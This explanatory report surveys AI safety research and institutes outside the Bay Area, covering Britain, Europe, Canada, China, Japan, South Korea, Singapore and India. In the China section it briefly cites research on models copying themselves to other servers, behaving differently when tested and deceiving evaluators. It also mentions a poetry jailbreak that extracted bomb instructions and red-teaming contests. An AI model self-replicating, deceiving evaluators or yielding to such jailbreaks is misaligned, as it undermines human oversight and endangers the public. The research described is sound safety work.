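Government matters far more to safety research in London than in Berkeley. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He was quoting de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter described current safety techniques as having "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Few safety researchers in Berkeley can reach a head of government so directly. The institute's American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It also had no permanent leader in November and had stopped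 publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The institute pays less than AI companies do. Its top rate is £145,000 (about $195,000), and the New York Times reported that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at those companies. Some of them call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. High turnover would make it harder for the institute to build up experienced supervisors, on whom the Bay Area cluster depends, but it would also send people with government experience into companies and non-profits.

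The institute's distance from the American companies matters most when it wants to test their models. It has no regulatory power and relies on voluntary agreements. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The company had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list all the models (The Indian Express, *UK given access to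 safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Even when it has access, the institute may see less than a company's own staff. It claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information on how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies share their safety methods but not their training data or procedures. A researcher who wants to change how a model is trained has to work for the company that trains it, which in London mostly means Google DeepMind.

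That may change, because the American companies are expanding there. OpenAI and Anthropic each had around 200 London staff in April 2026. Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base* reports that OpenAI then announced its first permanent office in the city, with room for over 500 people, and that Anthropic announced plans for 800 within days. Both sites are in or near King's Cross, close to Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's is due to open in the first quarter of 2027. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reports that British officials had courted Anthropic after its dispute with the American government over defence uses of its models. There is no sign of a large American company pulling its team out of London.

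These figures cover all staff, and nobody has published how many of them work on safety. Anthropic's head of northern Europe, Pip White, called London an important centre for research and business, but she also presented the new office as a response to customer growth, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic refuerza su expansión a Reino Unido*. Most of the new jobs could therefore be in sales and support. The expansion may also make hiring harder for the institute and the non-profits. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that the American companies have taken record amounts of office space and are squeezing local start-ups, which have more room to raise pay than a civil service body does.

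### Continental Europe and Canada

Beyond Britain, McAleese's list becomes very thin.

| City | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | – | 50 | European AI Office |
| Paris | – | 19 | SaferAI, CeSIA |
| Geneva | – | 10 | Simon Institute |
| Prague | 10 | – | ACS, GoodAI |
| Zurich | 3 | – | Lakera |
| Montreal | 10 | – | LawZero |

Prague and Zurich together have 13 technical FTEs, fewer than Apollo Research alone. Policy work is stronger, mainly because of the European Union. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information from them and fine them, which the British institute cannot do. McAleese's figure of 50 is a guess at how many of its staff work on safety, and the whole office is considerably larger. Many of its jobs are on fixed-term contracts,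 and they are generally open only to EU citizens, so British and American researchers would usually find it harder to join.

The two Paris groups deal mainly with policy. SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk, and CeSIA does advocacy and training. France also has a national AI safety institute, but it is a network of existing public agencies, so it created far fewer new jobs than the British one. Prague has the ACS group at Charles University, which studies interactions among many AI systems and people, and GoodAI, a private company. Lakera, in Zurich, makes software that protects AI systems from hostile inputs.

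The list has no technical organisation with a clear main office in Berlin, and at least one safety group has left the city. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, moved its headquarters from Berlin to London around 2020. One of the German groups most clearly focused on safety is in Tübingen, a small university city in the south-west, where researchers at the ELLIS Institute work on alignment.

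Much of the continent's research happens in university departments, which McAleese's list mostly leaves out. Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich studies attacks on machine-learning models. Academics in Italy recently used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of an AI model.

Canada's main centre is Montreal, largely because of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He founded Mila, a large machine-learning institute, and in 2025 started LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems that are safe by design. He also sits on the British institute's advisory board. Most researchers at Mila work on other topics, so its size is a poor guide to the number working on safety. Counting Krueger's group in Montreal would raise the city's technical total on McAleese's list from 10 to as many as 25, more than the list's total for continental Europe, though some of his students may have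 stayed in Cambridge. Toronto is not on the list, even though professors such as David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse work on safety there.

The Canadian government opened its own AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual funding. Much of the Canadian money pays for research at universities.

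## Who does AI safety research in China?

Universities and state-backed institutes do most of China's AI safety research. China has few independent non-profits, which make up much of the field in Berkeley and London, and its counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute is a network with no staff of its own.

### The main groups

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, the only Chinese entry on McAleese's technical list, works on alignment. It is best known for Safe RLHF, a variant of the usual method for training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Raters normally pick the better of two answers, weighing helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. Yang's group had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harm under a fixed limit.

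Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, has 145 top-cited safety articles by ETO's count, more than any other organisation in the world. Carnegie Mellon has 126. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) works on policy, and in July 2026 it drew more than 300 people to a forum in Shanghai, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). In the same month, the university's College of AI opened an AI safety hub named Qingzhi.

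The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a large group of state research institutes. Yi Zeng, a professor there, also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which was founded in 2024 and studies ethics, governance, and how to control systems more capable than people. Two of the academy's institutes helped build FlagSafe, a set of safety tools that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in May 2026 with Peking University and others. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes work on attacking models, defending them, and examining their internal workings.

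BAAI trains its own models, and safety is a small part of what it does. The same is true of most state-backed bodies in the field, according to *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to an exception because it has a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI. Its researchers built SALAD-Bench, a safety test for language models, and OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating them, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank IAPS. But the laboratory also develops InternLM, a family of language models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that capability and safety should rise at the same rate, which he calls the 45-degree line. He also chairs the group that drafts China's national standards on AI safety.

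The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank under the industry ministry. It runs safety assessments that companies can register for, and it leads an industry alliance that probably gives it considerable influence over developers.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It has no budget of its own, and its members already had jobs at Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and similar places. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, its website was at first only in English and described its purpose as representing China in dialogue with foreign institutes. Since then, its public activity has mostly been meetings. In 2025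 it hosted the first full session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, an annual industry gathering in Shanghai. In 2026 it held a closed-door discussion there on AI safety and critical infrastructure.

Concordia AI is the Chinese organisation most like a Western safety non-profit. Brian Tse founded it in Beijing as a "social enterprise". It tests models and publishes a newsletter and a regular report on the state of AI safety in China. Its online risk monitor plots the capability of 47 leading models against their safety in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

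Chinese companies publish safety research too. By ETO's count, Tencent published 162 articles between 2019 and 2024, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76, compared with 124 from Meta.

### How large the field is, and why the counts disagree

Concordia AI has the most useful measure of growth, a count of technical papers from Chinese groups on "frontier AI safety", the safety of the most capable general-purpose models. Its second report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous half year. It also named 11 research groups that had written a substantial part of them, whether or not those groups call themselves safety groups.

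The latest edition appeared on 14 July 2026, covers the twelve months to June, and comes with an online database of papers and groups. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China that month, went through the database for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He reports that output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026, which is three to four times the 15 a month in early 2024. Some of the earlier growth may reflect better coverage, since the database started in 2023 and probably missed more papers in its first months than it does now.

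Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries together publish between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. He got that range by asking AI chatbots, so it supports only the rough conclusion that China probably publishes fewer, though not ten times fewer.

Other counts give very different answers to the question of how China compares with the United States.

| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
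|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2025 | Technical staff at safety organisations | 10 FTEs | 349 FTEs |
| ETO | English-language articles, broad definition, 2019–2024 | 6,772 | 11,829 |
| Stanford AI Index 2026 | Papers on responsible AI, 2025 | 812 | 394 |
| Concordia AI | Papers on frontier AI safety, mid-2026 | 50–60 a month | – |

McAleese's narrow count leaves out most of the Chinese groups because Tsinghua is a university, Shanghai AI Laboratory is a developer, CAICT is a ministry think tank, and CnAISDA has no staff to count. He found more of the policy groups, which deal with foreigners, than of the laboratories.

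ETO's figure is far too high as a measure of work on the most capable models, even though it excludes articles published only in Chinese. If Chinese output grew steadily at the rate ETO reports, it reached about 2,100 articles in 2024. At the rate Concordia AI reports for early 2024, the year's total would be about 180, less than a tenth as many. The other articles meet only ETO's broader definition.

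The AI Index figures come from CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a summary for investors. "Responsible AI" usually covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. China overtook the United States on this measure within a single year, a change so sudden that it may be due as much to which papers the index collected as to what researchers did. The paper counts show that China is a major producer of safety research under any broad definition, but not how many people there spend most of their time on it.

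### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", whereas English uses "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for keeping out attackers. In *ChinAI #343*, an issue of his translation newsletter, Ding translates the subject of a CAICT report as "safety/security". Taibo's English article about FlagSafe calls it a "security platform", although much of the work it describes would be called safety in Berkeley. When British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of their institute, the Chinese translation could have stayed the same.

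For the state, *anquan* also covers stopping chatbots from giving answers that the Communist Party forbids. In September 2025 the main standards body for the field issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the framework over loss of control and the abuse of models that anyone can download, along with the Party's usual emphasis on "information content risks", which include forbidden answers. Labenz lists the best-known forbidden subjects as Tibet, Taiwan and Tiananmen. In many Chinese services the model would answer a question about them, but a separate monitor cuts off the answer.

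A Chinese company's *anquan* department may include people who study how to prevent a model from deceiving its users, people who defend the servers and people who filter political speech. Counting everyone in such departments would overstate the number of safety researchers in the sense used here, while searching for the English word "safety" would miss some of them. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes talks between scientists about catastrophic risk, but argues that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies, and that the Party's goals limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do.

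The English name of CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, lists safety before development, but the Chinese name reverses the order and translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

### How people enter the field

In China, researchers usually enter the field through a doctorate rather than a fellowship. Students join the lab of a professor who works on safety, publish papers, and then compete for an academic post or take a job at a company. The professors who lead the field there mostly rose through ordinary academic careers, and Labenz found them much more like American professors than like the outsiders who first warned about AI in the United States.

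ChinaTalk's author, who used to live in Beijing, knew ambitious people there who wanted to work on AI safety full time but could not see how to earn a living from it. Doctoral places are underfunded, and state bodies have few positions. Families and peers expect graduates to find a "real" job eventually, so AI safety remains a hobby for many people.

Funding explains much of this. The 2016 Charity Law places Chinese charities under the Party's leadership, and donors favour approved causes such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, while charities in the United States received $557 billion. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from getting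 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. Coefficient Giving therefore could not easily fund AI safety research in Beijing as it has in Berkeley, and China has no similar funder of its own, despite having 539 billionaires on Forbes's list.

ChinaTalk's explanation fits the structure of the field well, and better than the idea that Chinese graduates don't care about AI safety. However, an author who met people through a shared interest in the subject would naturally have met the ones who care.

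Companies also do safety work. Alibaba has reported on its alignment methods, its content filters and its attempts to break its own models. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter noted a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It is unclear how many jobs in such departments involve research rather than content filtering.

Tsinghua's new hub may bring something like the fellowship route to China. Speakers at the launch, which Labenz attended, named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models for it. The hub plans to pay for its students to visit similar centres abroad and to invite foreign researchers to Beijing for residencies. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. According to Labenz, the organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university. If it came from private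 donors, the obstacles ChinaTalk describes can be overcome, at least by a body inside a leading university.

### Exchange with researchers abroad

The longest-running exchange is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started it in October 2023. Yao is a Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua's College of AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026.

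Participants usually sign a joint statement. The Shanghai meeting dealt with keeping advanced AI under human control. In London, the scientists turned to people using AI for attacks. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, and called on governments to work together to defend against cyberattacks and biological misuse. The statements are not binding, but they show that some of China's most senior computer scientists are willing to sign warnings about catastrophic risk, which matters in a system where credentials are so important.

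People from Chinese organizations also contribute to wider efforts. For example, contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on research priorities, include people from CAICT and Alibaba.

Ideas about AI safety have spread mostly from the West to China. At the Tsinghua launch, Chinese researchers' slides credited Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research, the British institute and Palisade Research, an American non-profit. Managers at one large Chinese technology company told Labenz that they use an AI agent to write a daily report on the American debate about AI safety. He could find no English coverage of the Tsinghua launch, only the university's announcement in Chinese. But Western researchers make heavy use of Chinese models that anyone can download. Palisade used one to show that a model could hack into another server and copy itself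 there.

Several things limit the exchange. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, which has pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The restrictions presumably make it harder for Chinese universities to repeat experiments on the largest models, though they do not stop anyone from reading papers. In July 2026 American senators were preparing to add three more bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. In October China also introduced AI export controls. Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models, the main Chinese contribution to research abroad.

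Chinese rules also affect what researchers can publish. Colville, an analyst at an Australian think tank, gives the example of Z.ai in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The developer kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, but it took the list down and now says it will report future findings through state databases. China also requires companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville notes that American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either.

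There is suspicion on both sides. Labenz heard that some people in China see AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down, although he met nobody who said they believed it. Organisers of the private talks between foreign and Chinese experts sometimes preferred to keep him out because he was a podcaster. The American and Chinese governments planned to start their own dialogue on AI in November 2026. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, expects little from binding agreements but thinks talks could help the two countries share ways of testing models.

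### How much of the work concerns loss of control?

Observers disagree about whether Chinese researchers share the fears that shaped the field in Berkeley. Kyle Chan argues in *China is scared of AI* (September 2026) that China worries less about AI as a threat to humanity than about deepfakes of its leaders, children's dependence on chatbots and social unrest. Chinese companies have less computing power and think AI systems capable of rapidly improving themselves are still a long way off. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer responds to this kind of argument that Beijing does take the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

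Both mainly describe officials and companies, and official statements have changed quickly. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances. The third version of the governance framework followed in September, and the risks it lists include models that deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. The framework sets no binding duties for developers based on how capable their models are.

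Chinese companies have published little evidence of testing for such risks. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. Companies may test in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American firms, so the 3.6% alone is of little use for comparing the two countries.

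In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that openly available models could make working copies of themselves without human help. In 2025, Chinese university researchers published a study of whether models behave differently when they detect a safety test, and DeceptionBench, a set of tests for deceptive behaviour. A 2026 paper is motivated by the concern that a model may appear to comply while its internal representations remain unaligned. Some of the research reflects China's investment in robotics. One group showed that altered images or instructions could make robot-control models fail, and six months later proposed a defence. They trained the model to withstand disturbances before teaching it specific tasks, and it kept most of that resistance afterwards.

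Labenz chose these papers as examples of overlap with Western work and had not studied all of them closely. His impression was that Chinese safety research as a whole is less speculative than American research, with more attention to reliability and protecting minors. The counts are consistent with this impression. Papers on the safety of the most capable models were a small fraction of China's broad total in 2024, and only some of those concern loss of control. But that fraction has been growing fast, and it is large enough to show that Chinese researchers do not work only on censorship and reliability.

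Differences in vocabulary may hide some of what Chinese and American safety researchers have in common. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether his colleagues discussed their personal estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, as people in the Bay Area do over lunch. The professor said no, and was surprised that Americans did. He said his colleagues did not really read *AI 2027* either, because its account of US-China rivalry made it too political.

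## What has been built in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India?

McAleese's technical list has no organisation whose main office is clearly in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India, mainly because universities and state research bodies do most of the work there. Each of the four governments has set up an AI safety institute of some kind.

| Country | Institute began | Host | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
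| Japan | February 2024 | A state IT agency | Guides for companies, evaluation tools |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Testing methods, joint tests with other institutes |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state electronics and telecoms laboratory | Policy, evaluation and technical research |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | A network of universities and other bodies | Research projects at those bodies |

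### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened about six weeks after then prime minister Fumio Kishida announced it, according to an interview with one of its deputy directors, Kenji Hiramoto, in マイナビニュース's *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026). A diagram from J-AISI (2026) shows twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations taking part. The five include the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the state IT agency IPA, which houses the secretariat. The director, Akiko Murakami, used to work at IBM's research laboratory in Japan and is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

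J-AISI has mostly written guidance. It began by comparing Japan's AI guidelines for businesses with an American risk framework, so that a firm following one could see what the other required. It then published guides to evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, managing data and appointing a chief AI officer. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency, which many people would class as AI ethics.

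内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan from Japan's Cabinet Office, acknowledges that in April 2026 J-AISI still could not evaluate models itself, and blames a lack of people and money. NII prepared data for checking the answers of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI shared it abroad under its own name. NEC and other contractors built an automated evaluation tool, which J-AISI also published as its own. The contractors' work probably explains why J-AISI reports releasing an evaluation tool in September 2025, while The Japan News' *AI Safety Agency to Triple Staff to Bolster Defenses Against ‘Backdoors’* (2025) described J-AISI two months later as unable to develop one.

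The government has promised J-AISI far more staff, but its targets vary. In November 2025 it planned to expand the institute from about 30 people to about 100. On 19 December a ruling-party committee asked for 60 as a first step, and on the same day the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 people for the fiscal year ending March 2027 and 100 two years later, with no date for 200. J-AISI received ¥380 million in one supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the next, 23 times as much. But in March 2026 it still had about 30 people, and by Hiramoto's account about a third of them held another post.

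J-AISI has trouble hiring because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what it can pay. The ruling-party committee wanted it to be free to pay more. The Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Five would work on guidelines for sectors such as health care and robotics, and three on security. J-AISI lacks experienced evaluators, and these officials will struggle to gain that experience in a year or two, but it is also recruiting researchers directly.

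Much of J-AISI's planned work now concerns security. It is to check foreign-made models for backdoors (hidden ways to gain access) and for attempts to influence users' political ideas. The roadmap also covers deepfakes, copyright, and tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In July 2026, soon after Anthropic launched Mythos, the cabinet called for a much stronger institute because of the growing threat of cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*. J-AISI has had a cooperation agreement with Anthropic since October 2025, whose main terms cover sharing information and developing tests together but not early access to models.

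Japan's independent AI safety community first gathered in 2018 but met regularly only after AI Safety Tokyo started in early 2023, according to *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, an appeal to donors on the forums. AI Safety Tokyo is a seminar group in the Shibuya district that has met weekly at some times and monthly at others to discuss a recent paper or policy. Its members include a physicist, a technology lawyer and staff of a small AI company, Noeon Research. After two years, its organiser, Blaine William Rogers, reported that 100 people had taken part in at least two hours of discussion, 52 of them had come back at least once, and 13 were regulars. He put typical attendance at seven.

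In March 2023 the London alignment company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya held a Japan Alignment Conference. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese organisation that funds alignment work, grew out of it. ALIGN runs study groups in Japanese, while AI Safety Tokyo works in English, which probably puts off many Japanese students. AI Safety Tokyo cooperates with Effective Altruism Japan. When Rogers applied for funding, he used a measure from that movement, writing that the group had turned at least four mid-career academics and professionals into highly engaged effective altruists.

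The largest event these groups have produced is the Technical AI Safety Conference, first held in 2024. The second was a one-day meeting in Tokyo with 169 attendees, according to the event page for *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*. The organisers invited papers on governance, existential risk and how people ought to treat machines. *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 call for papers* also asked for essays on subjects that are not prominent among Japanese researchers. In slides for a 2024 talk, Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN had similarly noted that Japan had paid relatively little attention to long-term risks from AI, while independent non-profits multiplied in the United States, Britain and Canada (Takahashi, 2024).

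Japan's independent groups mainly lack money. The appeal to donors puts the shortfall at about $2.1 million and estimates that the groups could usefully hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. It also claims that a researcher costs roughly half as much in Japan as in the United States. These figures are the fundraiser's own estimates. The whole sum would come to about $47,000 for each of the 45 people, which might pay a junior researcher in Tokyo but not a senior one to supervise them. The shortfall is less than a twentieth of J-AISI's last supplementary budget.

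### South Korea

South Korea's institute is part of ETRI, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and is based in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It opened with policy, evaluation and technology divisions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI, expected to have 18 by January 2025 and planned to reach about 30. Press reports at the time described this as too few. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis.

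Kim, the first director, stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would not get in the way of Korean AI companies expanding abroad. It started alongside a consortium of companies, universities and research bodies, each of which had to set out what it could contribute. According to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, guests at the launch included the chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT and the heads of two university centres, Alice Oh (Oh Hye-yeon) of the KAIST AI Research Institute and Lee Eun-joo of Seoul National University's AI Reliability Research Center. Oh studies, among other things, how language models handle different languages and cultures, and Lee is a communication scholar. Both work on harms to users of today's systems more than on loss of control.

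The host institution also shapes the topics. ETRI researchers spent over five years leading work on an international standard for testing AI systems, which ETRI announced as a historic first for the country. A laboratory of that kind naturally treats safety as a matter of agreed test procedures. ETRI also controls hiring, and the institute's careers page sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. If South Korea has an independent community like Tokyo's, it is little known abroad, and a Korean student who becomes interested in alignment through an online forum has no obvious local group to join.

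However, Korean research gets more notice than Japanese research. ETO counts 99 top-cited articles from South Korea and no more than 99 from Japan, which publishes more in total. The two countries' AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). The Korean side presented its methods for attacking models that handle images as well as text.

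### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) its AI safety institute. It had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. The institute develops language-model tests that it hopes other countries will adopt. It has also published the reports from two joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. One tested models in several languages, which matters to Singapore because it has four official languages and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Singapore also runs a yearly contest in which teams from several countries try to break a model's safeguards. J-AISI brought Japanese security firms to the January 2026 contest.

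Singapore has an unusually high share of top-cited safety articles, in good part because of NTU, which contributed to 75 of the country's 165 and is among the ten organisations with the most top-cited articles worldwide. Top-cited articles with a Singaporean author average 227 citations, close to the American average of 235 and well above the British average of 189.

Two things probably explain most of Singapore's high share. It has only a handful of research universities, which recruit internationally and publish in English, so it has few of the small colleges whose little-read papers lower the average in larger countries. ETO also credits an article to every author's country, which favours small countries with many foreign partners. The share comes to about 27 top-cited articles a year, a sign of well-connected universities rather than a large workforce.

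Singapore has influenced the field most as a host. In April 2025, the same week that a major machine-learning conference brought thousands of researchers to the city, the government held a meeting on AI safety for more than 100 people from 11 countries. The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Luke Ong of NTU. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

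The Consensus is a research agenda, and the people named in it are contributors rather than signatories to a pledge. It sorts its topics, without ranking them, into three areas that correspond to successive lines of defence. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying the result. Assessment covers measuring a system's risks, including dangerous abilities and the chance of losing control of it. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves, including systems too capable for people to check unaided. The Consensus also identifies work that rival companies and states would have reason to share, such as methods for measuring risk, since better measurement protects everyone and gives away little competitive advantage.

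The list is broad because everyone had to accept it, and it leaves out the hardest disagreement, over how much effort each area deserves. Its main value is that American and Chinese scientists, and staff of competing companies, agreed that loss of control belongs on the agenda.

Singapore's independent AI safety community is small. The Singapore AI Safety Hub organises events and provides workspace for people in the field. Singapore has money, widespread English and a well-connected university, but only about six million people, so it will depend on attracting researchers from abroad, many of whom could also go to London or San Francisco.

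### India

India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a small centre that works through universities and other partners. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Of that, ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), or 0.2%, was for safe and trusted AI. The first eight projects funded with this money included work on making a model forget particular data, reducing bias, protecting privacy and explaining decisions. A later round dealt largely with detecting deepfakes. None of these projects was mainly about misaligned or uncontrollable systems.

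The best-known academic group is the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. Balaraman Ravindran, a reinforcement learning specialist, leads the centre, which started in 2023 with $1 million from Google. Its researchers have built a dataset for measuring how language models stereotype people by caste, religion, gender and disability, which US datasets cover poorly. Ravindran also chaired the committee that drafted the government's AI governance guidelines, so the centre's views on which risks matter have influence in the government.

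People who want to work on alignment usually have to look beyond these institutions. One route has been Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, which offered placements of up to six months with groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR.AI. It was open to applicants from any country, and most of the host groups were outside India. Indian researchers can use such fellowships to get the references that employers in Berkeley want, but the fellowships do not increase the number of supervisors in India.

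India's output of safety articles has grown rapidly, but they get far fewer citations each than articles from China or the United States. This is partly because most of India's articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. A few well-known papers also raise India's average. Its 100 most-cited articles have about 162 citations each and together account for more than half of the country's citations. The other 2,200 or so have about six each, compared with about 14 for Chinese articles and 18 for American ones outside their own top 100.

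The most likely reason is that India has many engineering colleges, whose staff and doctoral students often need publications to advance. As AI became popular, many of them began to write about explaining or securing AI models, often for a particular use such as diagnosing disease. ETO's broad definition includes much of this work, but few of these papers would interest AI safety specialists elsewhere. Still, the growth shows that India has thousands of people with enough training to enter the field. It has far fewer senior researchers to guide them, partly because many of its strongest graduates do their doctorates abroad.

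The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, from 16 to 20 February 2026, brought much of the international field to India. Before the summit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in the International AI Safety Report's *完全性を期すための更新* (2026), a press release, that for India and the Global South AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions. He also called for fair access to computing power and data. The 2023 summit in Britain had concentrated instead on the dangers of the most capable models.

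For researchers, the most concrete result was a document on evaluating AI models, which the network of AI safety institutes released at its fifth meeting, held alongside the summit. The members agreed, among other things, that every evaluation should have a clear purpose. There was also a side event called AI Safety Connect Day. Indian researchers met the people who run the tests, but India was not in the network. J-AISI still listed ten members in July 2026, including Singapore, South Korea and Kenya.

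### What the origins did to the topics

The contrast is clearest in Japan, where two communities grew up in Tokyo at the same time. Officials and companies built J-AISI, which produced guides, standards and tools for checking products. A foreign-influenced network with EA links built AI Safety Tokyo and its conference, where alignment and existential risk are common topics. South Korea's two university centres and the IIT Madras group in India work on harms that people already suffer, as university groups often do when their partners are ministries and companies. Universities in Singapore are closer to the international mainstream of machine learning, which is why their papers attract so many citations. Singapore's government invited people from every camp.

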